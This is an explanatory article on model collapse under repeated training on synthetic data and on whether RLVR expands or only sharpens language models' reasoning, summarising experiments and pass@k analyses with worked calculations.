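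Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations made up an artificial dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained on that. The researchers continued to generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times. In one version they kept none of the original data after the start, and in the other they mixed a random 10% of it into every generation.

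They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the articles. For the version without original data, the paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28, or an increase of 20 to 28 points over the average of 34 that the paper gives for the model trained on the real articles. On either reading, the later models were worse but still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning. With 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

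Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score how likely its successors' texts were. Later generations produced more text that scored as likely, so most of their output became more ordinary, but they also produced some texts that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with architecture, while generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers penalised repeated phrases to test whether repetition was causing the collapse, but this made the models worse, doubling the perplexity.

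They trace collapse to three sources of error:

- Finite sampling: a limited set of outputs leaves out some of what the model could have written, and the rarest material is the likeliest to be missing.
- Limited expressiveness: the successor may be unable to represent the data. Someone who describes the heights of a mixed group of toddlers and adults by a single bell curve will put most people at a height that almost nobody has, however many people they measure.
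- Imperfect learning: the training procedure may fail to find the best description even when the model could represent it and the data are unlimited.

The method used to generate text from a model can distort the data further. The OPT experiment used beam search, which kept the five most promising continuations at each step and ended with a highly probable text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForTIFAI* that such methods over-represent common material even if the model is perfect. This is a form of sharpening, and here it reduces variety. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from sampling and how much from favoring probable text.

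### How a finite sample loses rare items

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model produces a certain item, such as an unusual word, with probability 1%. The next model sees 100 outputs and copies their proportions exactly. The probability that the item is missing from all 100 is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

Suppose an item makes up 1% of a model's output, and a new model learns to reproduce the item frequencies in 100 random samples of that output. There is a 37% chance that the item is missing from the samples, in which case the new model gives it a probability of zero and no later generation can recover it. There is also a 37% chance that it appears exactly once and keeps its share, and a 26% chance that it appears more often and gains share. Its expected share therefore stays at 1%, but Shumailov and colleagues show that if this process is repeated for long enough, a single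 item makes up the whole output. The probability that a given item is the one that remains equals its original share, so an item that starts at 1% eventually disappears with probability 99%.

Overall variety falls more slowly. Let H be the probability that two random outputs of the current model differ. Each output of the next model traces back to one of the 100 draws. Two random outputs trace back to the same draw with probability 1/100, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they differ with probability H. The expected value of H therefore shrinks by 1% in each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or 37%, of its starting value. Geneticists use the same calculation for the loss of variants in a small, isolated population.

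With 10,000 draws instead of 100, an item with a probability of 1% is almost certain to survive one generation, and H takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37%. But an item with a probability of one in 10,000 is now about as likely to be lost as the 1% item was with 100 draws. Larger samples protect common knowledge very well but leave the rarest material at risk. This fits an experiment by Suresh and colleagues, in which the time models took to forget a word was proportional, or nearly proportional, to how often the word had appeared in the original data.

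A little outside data changes the outcome a good deal. In King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a press release, researchers suggest that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse. The 100-draw example gives some idea of why this might be so. Suppose that one draw in each generation comes from the original source and the other 99 from the current model. Two different draws then include the outside one 2% of the time, and if H₀ is the original value of H, the expected value in the next generation is

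0.99 × (0.98H + 0.02H₀).

This settles at about 66% of H₀ instead of falling to zero. One outside draw per generation therefore prevents total collapse in this example, but it does not preserve rare knowledge, because an item with an original probability of 1% would still be absent from most generations.

### Keeping the old data

The experiments that made model collapse well known mostly discarded the old data at each step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. One model used the GPT-2 design and had 9 million parameters, and three used the Llama 2 design and had between 12 million and 125 million. Each model then wrote a new set of stories of the same size, which the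 researchers either used to replace the previous set or added to all the data collected so far. They then trained a new model on the result.

When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on unseen stories rose over the generations for every model. By the eighth generation, the largest model was producing garbled phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers tested a dataset that grew just as fast but contained only synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement, so the benefit of accumulation did not come from volume alone.

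The researchers found much the same with a model that generates the shapes of molecules. Its error stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation. With a model that generates faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the faces lost glasses and accessories but kept their major features. This loss is the early stage of collapse, and a small rise in average error can hide it. There is also reason for caution about the language results, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, at a kindergarten reading level. The supposedly real data therefore contained little of the rare material that human writing has and that collapse removes first.

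To explain the difference between replacing and accumulating, Gerstgrasser and colleagues turned to linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to noisy examples. Each fitted model labels a new batch of examples, with fresh noise, for the next. If there are d inputs, T examples in a batch and noise of variance σ², the first model has an expected error of

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount again, and the error after n generations is nE. If the batches accumulate, it is

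E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. The reason is that batch number i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the fitted model by only 1/i as much, and the squared error by 1/i². In the control condition, where the synthetic dataset grows but the old data go, the added error shrinks only as 1/i, and the total keeps growing slowly.

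| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. Unlike the mixture calculation in the theory section, this one adds no outside data after the first batch, so by generation 100 real data make up only 1% of the total. The real data still limit the error, but the hundredth model's error is 63% higher than the first's, even though it has learned from a hundred times as much data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that too much accumulated synthetic data can make the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Keeping the old data limits the damage in this calculation but gives no reason to expect progress.

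### Why a one-percent share can matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model. Their main analysis concerns a single model that learns from a mixture of real data, which follow one rule, and synthetic data, which follow a slightly different one. The proportions stay fixed as the dataset grows without limit. They did not follow a chain of generations.

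For example, suppose that real data follow y = 10x and synthetic data y = 11x. A model that fits a single line to 99% real and 1% synthetic data will arrive at y = 10.01x. More data of the same kind will make it more certain of 10.01 but won't bring it any closer to 10. If M is the squared error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone, and p is the synthetic share, the error that remains is about

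p²M.

The floor is one ten-thousandth of M for p = 1%, a hundredth for 10%, and a quarter for 50%. Any fixed share of synthetic data produces a floor, which is why the survey *Context Collapse* (2026) can give 0.1% as the harmful amount while Dohmatob and colleagues give 1%, and neither figure is a threshold. In regression with real data, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. If it equals M after a thousand examples, the floor from a 1% share becomes important only at around ten million. A 1% share therefore means that improvement must eventually stop, but the damage at that point may be very small.

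Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can degrade more than smaller ones when the synthetic data differ a lot from the real data. Once a model's size exceeds the number of training examples, the effect can reverse, but the error floor remains. They report that experiments with image classifiers and with GPT-2 models trained on synthetic children's stories agree with the theory.

Dohmatob and colleagues differ from Gerstgrasser and colleagues mainly in the kind of error they assume. In the accumulating regression that Gerstgrasser and colleagues study, each generation adds fresh random noise, which partly cancels out across batches. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic data are always wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. This difference also determines whether repeated checking helps. Real model output surely contains both kinds of error. Developers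 also have some control over the size of M, since a better generator produces data closer to the real rule.

The two groups also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a process collapses if its error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it collapses if more data no longer help. The accumulating regression, whose error never falls below its initial value, collapses only by the second definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four uses of the term in the literature, which partly explains why people cite this research as proof both that synthetic data ruin models and that they don't. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses in which the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and collapse may be less severe in realistic training.

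### Training on what surprises the model

Two studies published in journals in 2026 present methods for slowing collapse that don't require knowing which texts a model wrote. Both rely on the fact that a model's own writing tends to be unusually predictable to it.

Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes one such study from *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study's method and main figure match those in the earlier preprint by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues. Ordinary training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to each correct token. The researchers instead used what they call truncated cross-entropy, which sets the penalty to zero whenever the model gave the correct token a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. The model then learns only from the remaining tokens.

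They tested it on two models with about a billion parameters each, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, over six stages. At every stage, the latest model rewrote all the data from earlier stages, and the researchers added more human text. The share of fresh human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. This is closer to what might happen on the web than complete replacement is, although no developer rewrites its entire corpus for each new model.

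The preprint's headline result is that models trained with the new method can tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse, though its conclusion gives the figure as 1.7. The 2.3 figure comes from a test in which the model must prefer a true continuation of a passage to a false one, so guessing would score 50%. On the text that had been rewritten the most, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second generations with ordinary training, but took three generations to do so with the new method. Results on standard tests were less encouraging. On a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday situations, LLaMA fell from 58.5% to 45.7% with ordinary training on Wikipedia text, and from 61.8% to 48.4% with the new method. The new method's scores were higher at the start and at the end, but the decline was no smaller. The same was true of Gemma.

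The other study, *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024), chooses whole documents. *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* has now published it, according to the Italian news site Hashtag Sicilia. The researchers first reproduced collapse in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, much larger than those in the earlier experiments. In each of ten steps, a model continued 1,000 passages of human text and then trained on the resulting documents, so half of every document was still human text.

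In the main experiment, with Llama2-7B, the variety of the words fell by about 7.5% and the model's accuracy on the test of sensible endings fell by about 23%, both relative to their starting values. Training on human documents alone caused no comparable loss of variety. By the fifth step, the model responded to a description of a Bulgarian church with "The church is a", repeated dozens of times. Collapse was faster when the human passages were shorter and the model wrote more of each document. Accuracy fell by 16.3% after training on news articles but by only 1.7% after training on scientific abstracts.

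The researchers then let the documents accumulate and trained each model only on the 1,000 with the highest perplexity, meaning those the model was least likely to write. This largely prevented collapse and did about as well as training on human documents alone, sometimes better. However, the final pool still contained all 15,000 original human documents alongside roughly 10,000 generated ones. Since a model's own text tends to have the lowest perplexity, the filter probably picked mostly human documents. That would be useful for a developer who can't tell human text from generated text, but it is not evidence that a model can keep its variety once no human text remains. Perplexity is also a poor guide to truth, because a new falsehood can score as high as a new discovery.

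### How much of the web models now write

These experiments matter more now that model-written text is no longer rare. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through a detector that estimates the extent to which AI wrote or edited it. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%. In samples from 2026, about 10% of .com pages showed such signs, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

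The trend is clear, but the exact figures are uncertain. The detector flagged about 1% of pages even before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. The count also includes pages that people wrote and AI substantially edited. Only 10% to 15% of pages carried a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random selection. The 35% figure, which covers only dated pages, may therefore not hold for new pages in general.

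Even an exact figure would not show how much AI-written text leading models are trained on. The sample comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of raw web pages, and developers filter such material heavily before they use it. Kumari notes in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* that developers also differ in their datasets, filters and use of human feedback. Filtering may remove much of the AI-written text, but it may also let polished AI prose through and reject clumsy human prose. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, as the K2 Team did with the trillions of tokens from its own pipelines. The share in a training set could therefore be lower or much higher than the share on the web. Developers can also keep using older writing as AI text grows, since Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. The experiments that accumulate data are therefore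 a better model of the situation than those that replace it, at least for knowledge that existed before ChatGPT.

### Copying without selection

The web also differs from the experiments because people choose what to publish. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that in society at large, machine-generated text passes through human or institutional selection before it persists, whereas collapse research studies a closed technical loop. But this selection does not always favour what is true. In an example from Kumari, an AI system summarises a website's hands-on review of a gadget, a second website turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide. A model given all of these pages has several apparent confirmations of what may be one reviewer's mistake.

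Experiments on collapse are strong evidence that repeated, unselected imitation can destroy novelty. The rare material that disappears first may include the unusual methods and ideas that new work could start from. Gambetta and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which variety fell more sharply in tasks that required more creativity. The collapse experiments did not test training with a verifier, which is a different procedure. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of synthetic data for later research, and Dohmatob and colleagues wrote in 2024 that rigorous studies of filtering were still lacking. In one early test that Gambetta and colleagues cite, Feng and colleagues found that even simple verification against correct answers helped prevent collapse during fine-tuning.

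The 100-draw example shows why verification could make such a difference. Suppose the item with a probability of 1% is the only correct solution to a problem. If each model copies the last without selection, the solution's expected share stays at 1%, but there is a 99% chance that it eventually disappears. If a reliable checker examines the same 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is correct. In that case, a successor that learns perfectly from the accepted attempts will give the correct solution every time, and all other variety will be lost.

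## Experiments on reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts and uses an automatic checker, which the collapse experiments lacked, to score them. Developers used this method to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. These models solve far more problems on the first try than their base models. Researchers disagree about whether the training gave them new abilities or only made them more reliable at what they could already do occasionally.

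### One update, step by step

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In each update, the model writes a group of attempts at a problem, often eight, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. As in the 17 × 24 example, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, but it then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is called the attempt's advantage. GRPO makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

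If one attempt in eight passes, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a rare success changes the model strongly. Every token in the successful attempt gets the same credit, including any mistakes the model later corrected.

The rewards teach the model nothing when all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, because every advantage is then zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group avoids this. If the model solves the problem with probability p and the group has G attempts, the chance of a group with both passes and failures is

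1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 50%, 15% when p is 2%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. The model therefore gets a signal most often from problems it solves about half the time, and none from problems it never solves. Some versions of RLVR penalise every failure by a fixed amount instead of comparing it with the rest of the group. A group of failures then does change the model, but only by steering it away from what it tried, without showing it a solution.

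### Pass@k

To test whether RLVR adds abilities, researchers compare the pass@k of the base model with that of the trained model. For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or 0.6%, so its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 99.4%. Training that raises its success rate (pass@1) from 2% to 80% raises its pass@256 only to practically 100%. Researchers often use pass@k at large k to measure a model's "reasoning boundary", the set of problems it can solve at all, and by that measure the training in this example barely improved the model.

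Training can even lower pass@k. Suppose a second problem also starts at 2%, but its success rate falls to 0.1% because the model now usually uses a method that rarely works on it. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 still rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 61%. The trained model scores higher at small k and the base model scores higher at large k, so their curves cross when plotted against k.

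### Solutions the base model already had

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing repeatedly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The models had up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds and then pulled ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests with programming problems and visual mathematics problems gave the same pattern.

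The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others as well.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
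| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on the other problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms had a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the other problems, close to the base model's 69.1%.

Even though the average scores cross, the trained model could still solve some problems that the base model cannot, so Yue and colleagues looked at individual problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. They also measured the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resemble the ones the base model was most likely to write. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones. This is the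 sharpening described in the theory section, except that a checker determines which solutions become more likely.

There is less evidence from individual problems than from the curves. The base model left only seven AIME problems that the trained model could add, and the comparison of probabilities covered two problems. In a similar list of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that was missing from the base model's list. Later reports of the crossing also vary in strength. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop that would equal one problem on a test the size of AIME.

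Yue and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the space that a language model has to search. A program learning Go can start from random moves and still win some games, but random tokens almost never form a solution. RLVR therefore has to start from a pretrained model, and it learns from attempts that this model already tends to write. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did better in their experiments, where a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tried. This fits the information argument, since a pass or fail carries at most one bit, whereas a full solution from outside can contain steps that the model would never have generated.

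### Problems gained and lost

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied with ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too early and kept to a single field such as mathematics. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they trained for much longer and took several measures to keep the model exploring. For example, training discourages the model from straying far from a reference model, and they reset that reference model at intervals. They reported that the boundary of what the model could solve expanded and that new patterns of reasoning appeared, but they acknowledged losses in pass@k.

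In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues then examined two versions of the ProRL model and several other models problem by problem. Four of the researchers had worked on ProRL. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the starting model did. For the models in the table below, they allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

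| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the loss may not show when models get only a few attempts per problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the first ProRL model solved 28% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. After 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved 40% and the ProRL model only 30%. On a hard graph-colouring task, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, training raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both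 models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including another version of graph colouring, the ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

The raw counts make the imbalance look larger than it is, because there were more problems to lose than to gain. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 problems and failed on 841. Version 2 solved 5.7% of the problems the starting model had failed on, and failed on 6.8% of those it had solved. Some of the failures were also on questions of fact, which practice at reasoning would not answer. Chance adds to both gains and losses as well. If a model solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, then almost half the time, one of two sets of 4,096 attempts will include a solution and the other won't. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why losses exceeded gains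 for all six models. The counts support a weaker claim than the one Yue and colleagues made. RLVR adds some problems to those a model can solve, but it usually removes more.

### Too much training, or too little

The losses may come from how developers run RLVR rather than from the method itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight, and at that rate 256 failures in a row are practically impossible. Its pass@256 on that problem is therefore already close to the maximum. Ordinary RLVR keeps training on such problems, which can't raise pass@256 any further but narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

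In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. On two hard benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This method works only if failed attempts are penalized in their own right. The result suggests that steering a model away from its usual mistakes can help it find rare solutions.

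*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports this explanation with a method that helps preserve the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving that ability. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the remedy is more training of a suitable kind. Yao and colleagues analyse a single choice that a model makes while writing a solution. In the simplest case, the expected push that training gives to an option is proportional to

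the option's probability × (its average reward − the average reward over all options).

Suppose a model can start a solution with one of three methods. It picks A 50% of the time, and A succeeds in 60% of cases. It picks B 1% of the time, and B succeeds in 95% of cases. It picks C the rest of the time, and C never works. The average success rate is 31%. The push on a method is its probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and that average, which gives 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for A and 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.006 for B. A grows quickly at the expense of C, and B's share also shrinks, although B is the best method. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage, in which the boundary can contract.

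Once C has almost disappeared, the average is about 60%. B raises the average slightly above A, so each time the model tries B, training shifts some probability from A to B. The boundary can expand in this exploration stage. But if B's share has already fallen to 0.1%, it appears in fewer than one group in a hundred, and recovery may take longer than any training run. Chen and colleagues saw no recovery in 20 passes. Yao and colleagues therefore propose updating the model only on attempts that did worse than the group's average. In their experiments, this preserved most of the base model's variety.

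### Lucky answers and reliable ones

Another reply is that pass@k itself may be a poor measure of reasoning, because most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, which a model can get right by wrong reasoning or luck. If a problem has 30 possible answers and a model picks at random, its pass@256 is 99.98%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar real case, a set of probability problems with 30 different answers, on which the base model's pass@k reached 100% after 8,192 attempts.

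In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts an attempt as a success only if both its written reasoning (chain of thought) and its answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts (K) up to 1,024.

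They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and that 90% of these reach the right answer, while flawed reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.34. Attempts with sound reasoning score 0.56 above this on average and flawed ones 0.24 below it, so training favours sound reasoning overall. This holds only if sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning on the problem. By the same calculation, training will favour a shortcut if it gives the right answer more reliably than an honest attempt does.

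Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and checked those that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for five of six such problems, with a seventh case unclear, and the trained model did so for four of six. Luck therefore does not explain all of the base model's success at large k. Yue and colleagues read carefully but covered only a handful of problems, while the other group's judging model covered many but may accept bad reasoning.

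Dragoi and colleagues replace pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and that for k = 256 most of the weight is on thresholds below 1%. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five kinds of computer-generated mathematics problem and tested it on variants that differed from the training problems. The starting model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. These figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0% after GRPO, and to 33.6% and 23.3% after a version of GRPO designed to keep the model exploring. The gains on these unfamiliar variants are large, but they show greater reliability, which Yue and colleagues never disputed. At both thresholds, a problem whose success rate rises from 5% to 85%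 counts the same as one whose rate rises from zero to 85%.

### Problems where the base model fails

The most direct test is to train a model on problems that the base model can't solve and see whether it learns to solve them. Ordinary RLVR stalls on such problems because a group of attempts with no success gives no training signal. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), a model had to find paths through a graph and at first never produced a correct one. Rewards for partial progress, incentives for variety and finer credit assignment all failed to help. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set eventually enabled the model to solve the hard version, without any change to the algorithm. Someone has to supply the easier problems, unless the model generates its own, as in the system Absolute Zero.

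Partial credit did work in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used programming tasks that the starting model never solved. Each task came with several tests, and training first rewarded the model for the share its program passed. For about 450 steps, the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Then its success rate rose steeply, and it came close to 100% after training switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The results of the two experiments may differ because a program that passes more tests is often closer to a correct one, whereas a path that starts well may still be a dead end.

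*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A small Qwen model produced a certain behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Rewards for partial progress raised this to nearly 50%, while all-or-nothing rewards failed. However, a behaviour with a probability of 0.5% would have a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), so this case is closer to amplification than to a new ability.

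*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on problems a model can solve can also help it solve problems that were previously out of its reach. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, and the base model can do every step but gets each one right only 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 0.02%. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it solves the 40-step problem on 13% of attempts.

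Cai and colleagues report the broadest results of this kind. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote between 20 and 43 solutions to these problems, and the weaker model learned to imitate them and then trained with GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models also failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

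Two problems weaken this experiment as evidence about RLVR. First, the teacher's solutions are outside data, and the experiment did not include a model trained only to imitate them, so the results don't show how much GRPO contributed. Second, the base models did suspiciously badly. Qwen2.5-7B solved 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found that it solved 23 when allowed up to 1,024. The DeepSeek model, which Wen and colleagues used to judge reasoning, solved only 5. Cai and colleagues do not say what limit, if any, they set on answer length. If the software cut off long answers, training may have partly taught the models to finish in time.

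*AuXSpec* (2026) is a cleaner exception to the crossing. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications that a computer can run as tests. Of 300 problems, the model solved 33 within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. The starting model scored 85.7% with 256 attempts, which was below the trained model's score with eight. The gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve. The curves were not close to crossing at 256 attempts, though they might still meet at some much larger number.

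### Small models, short runs and familiar problems

These experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards. Wen and colleagues note that most studies stop at 32 billion parameters because of the cost. The longest run in Yue and colleagues' table lasted 450 steps on 2,000 problems. Leading developers train much larger models for longer and on many more kinds of task, but they rarely release the base models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The largest models in Wu and colleagues' table lost a smaller share of problems than the ProRL models did, but they came from different developers and training recipes, so it is risky to infer a trend from them.

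The tests may also favour the base models. Dragoi and colleagues warn that popular benchmarks may have been in the models' pretraining data. A base model that has seen a solution is likely to reproduce it at least once in 256 attempts, which leaves RLVR nothing to add. This would help explain why gains appear more often outside familiar mathematics. Of the 48 problems that version 2 of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the compatible view that RLVR mostly sharpens performance where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the limits of what that model can do.

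Most of the experiments also gave the model one attempt and then graded it. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model that can act, see what happens and try again might collect experience that its base model would never have produced. The K2 Team trained a model this way, using sandboxes and search engines, but none of the comparisons above tested that approach.

### What would count as a new ability

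Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible string a probability above zero. In the strictest sense, therefore, training cannot add a solution that the base model could not have written. Yue and colleagues concede that if k, the number of sampled answers, were astronomically large, even random tokens would include the right reasoning. But this standard would rule out learning altogether. It would imply that AlphaZero could play chess before any training, because its network already gave some probability to every legal move, and so to every game it later won.

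A useful definition of a new ability has to specify how many attempts are allowed. With k attempts, a problem is roughly within reach if the success rate is above 1/k, the threshold Yao and colleagues use. The model that goes from one success in 1.6 million attempts to one in eight has therefore gained an ability for anyone who can't run millions of attempts, while the one that goes from 2% to 80% has become more reliable. The threshold falls as computing gets cheaper, so anyone claiming that a model has gained an ability has to state k.

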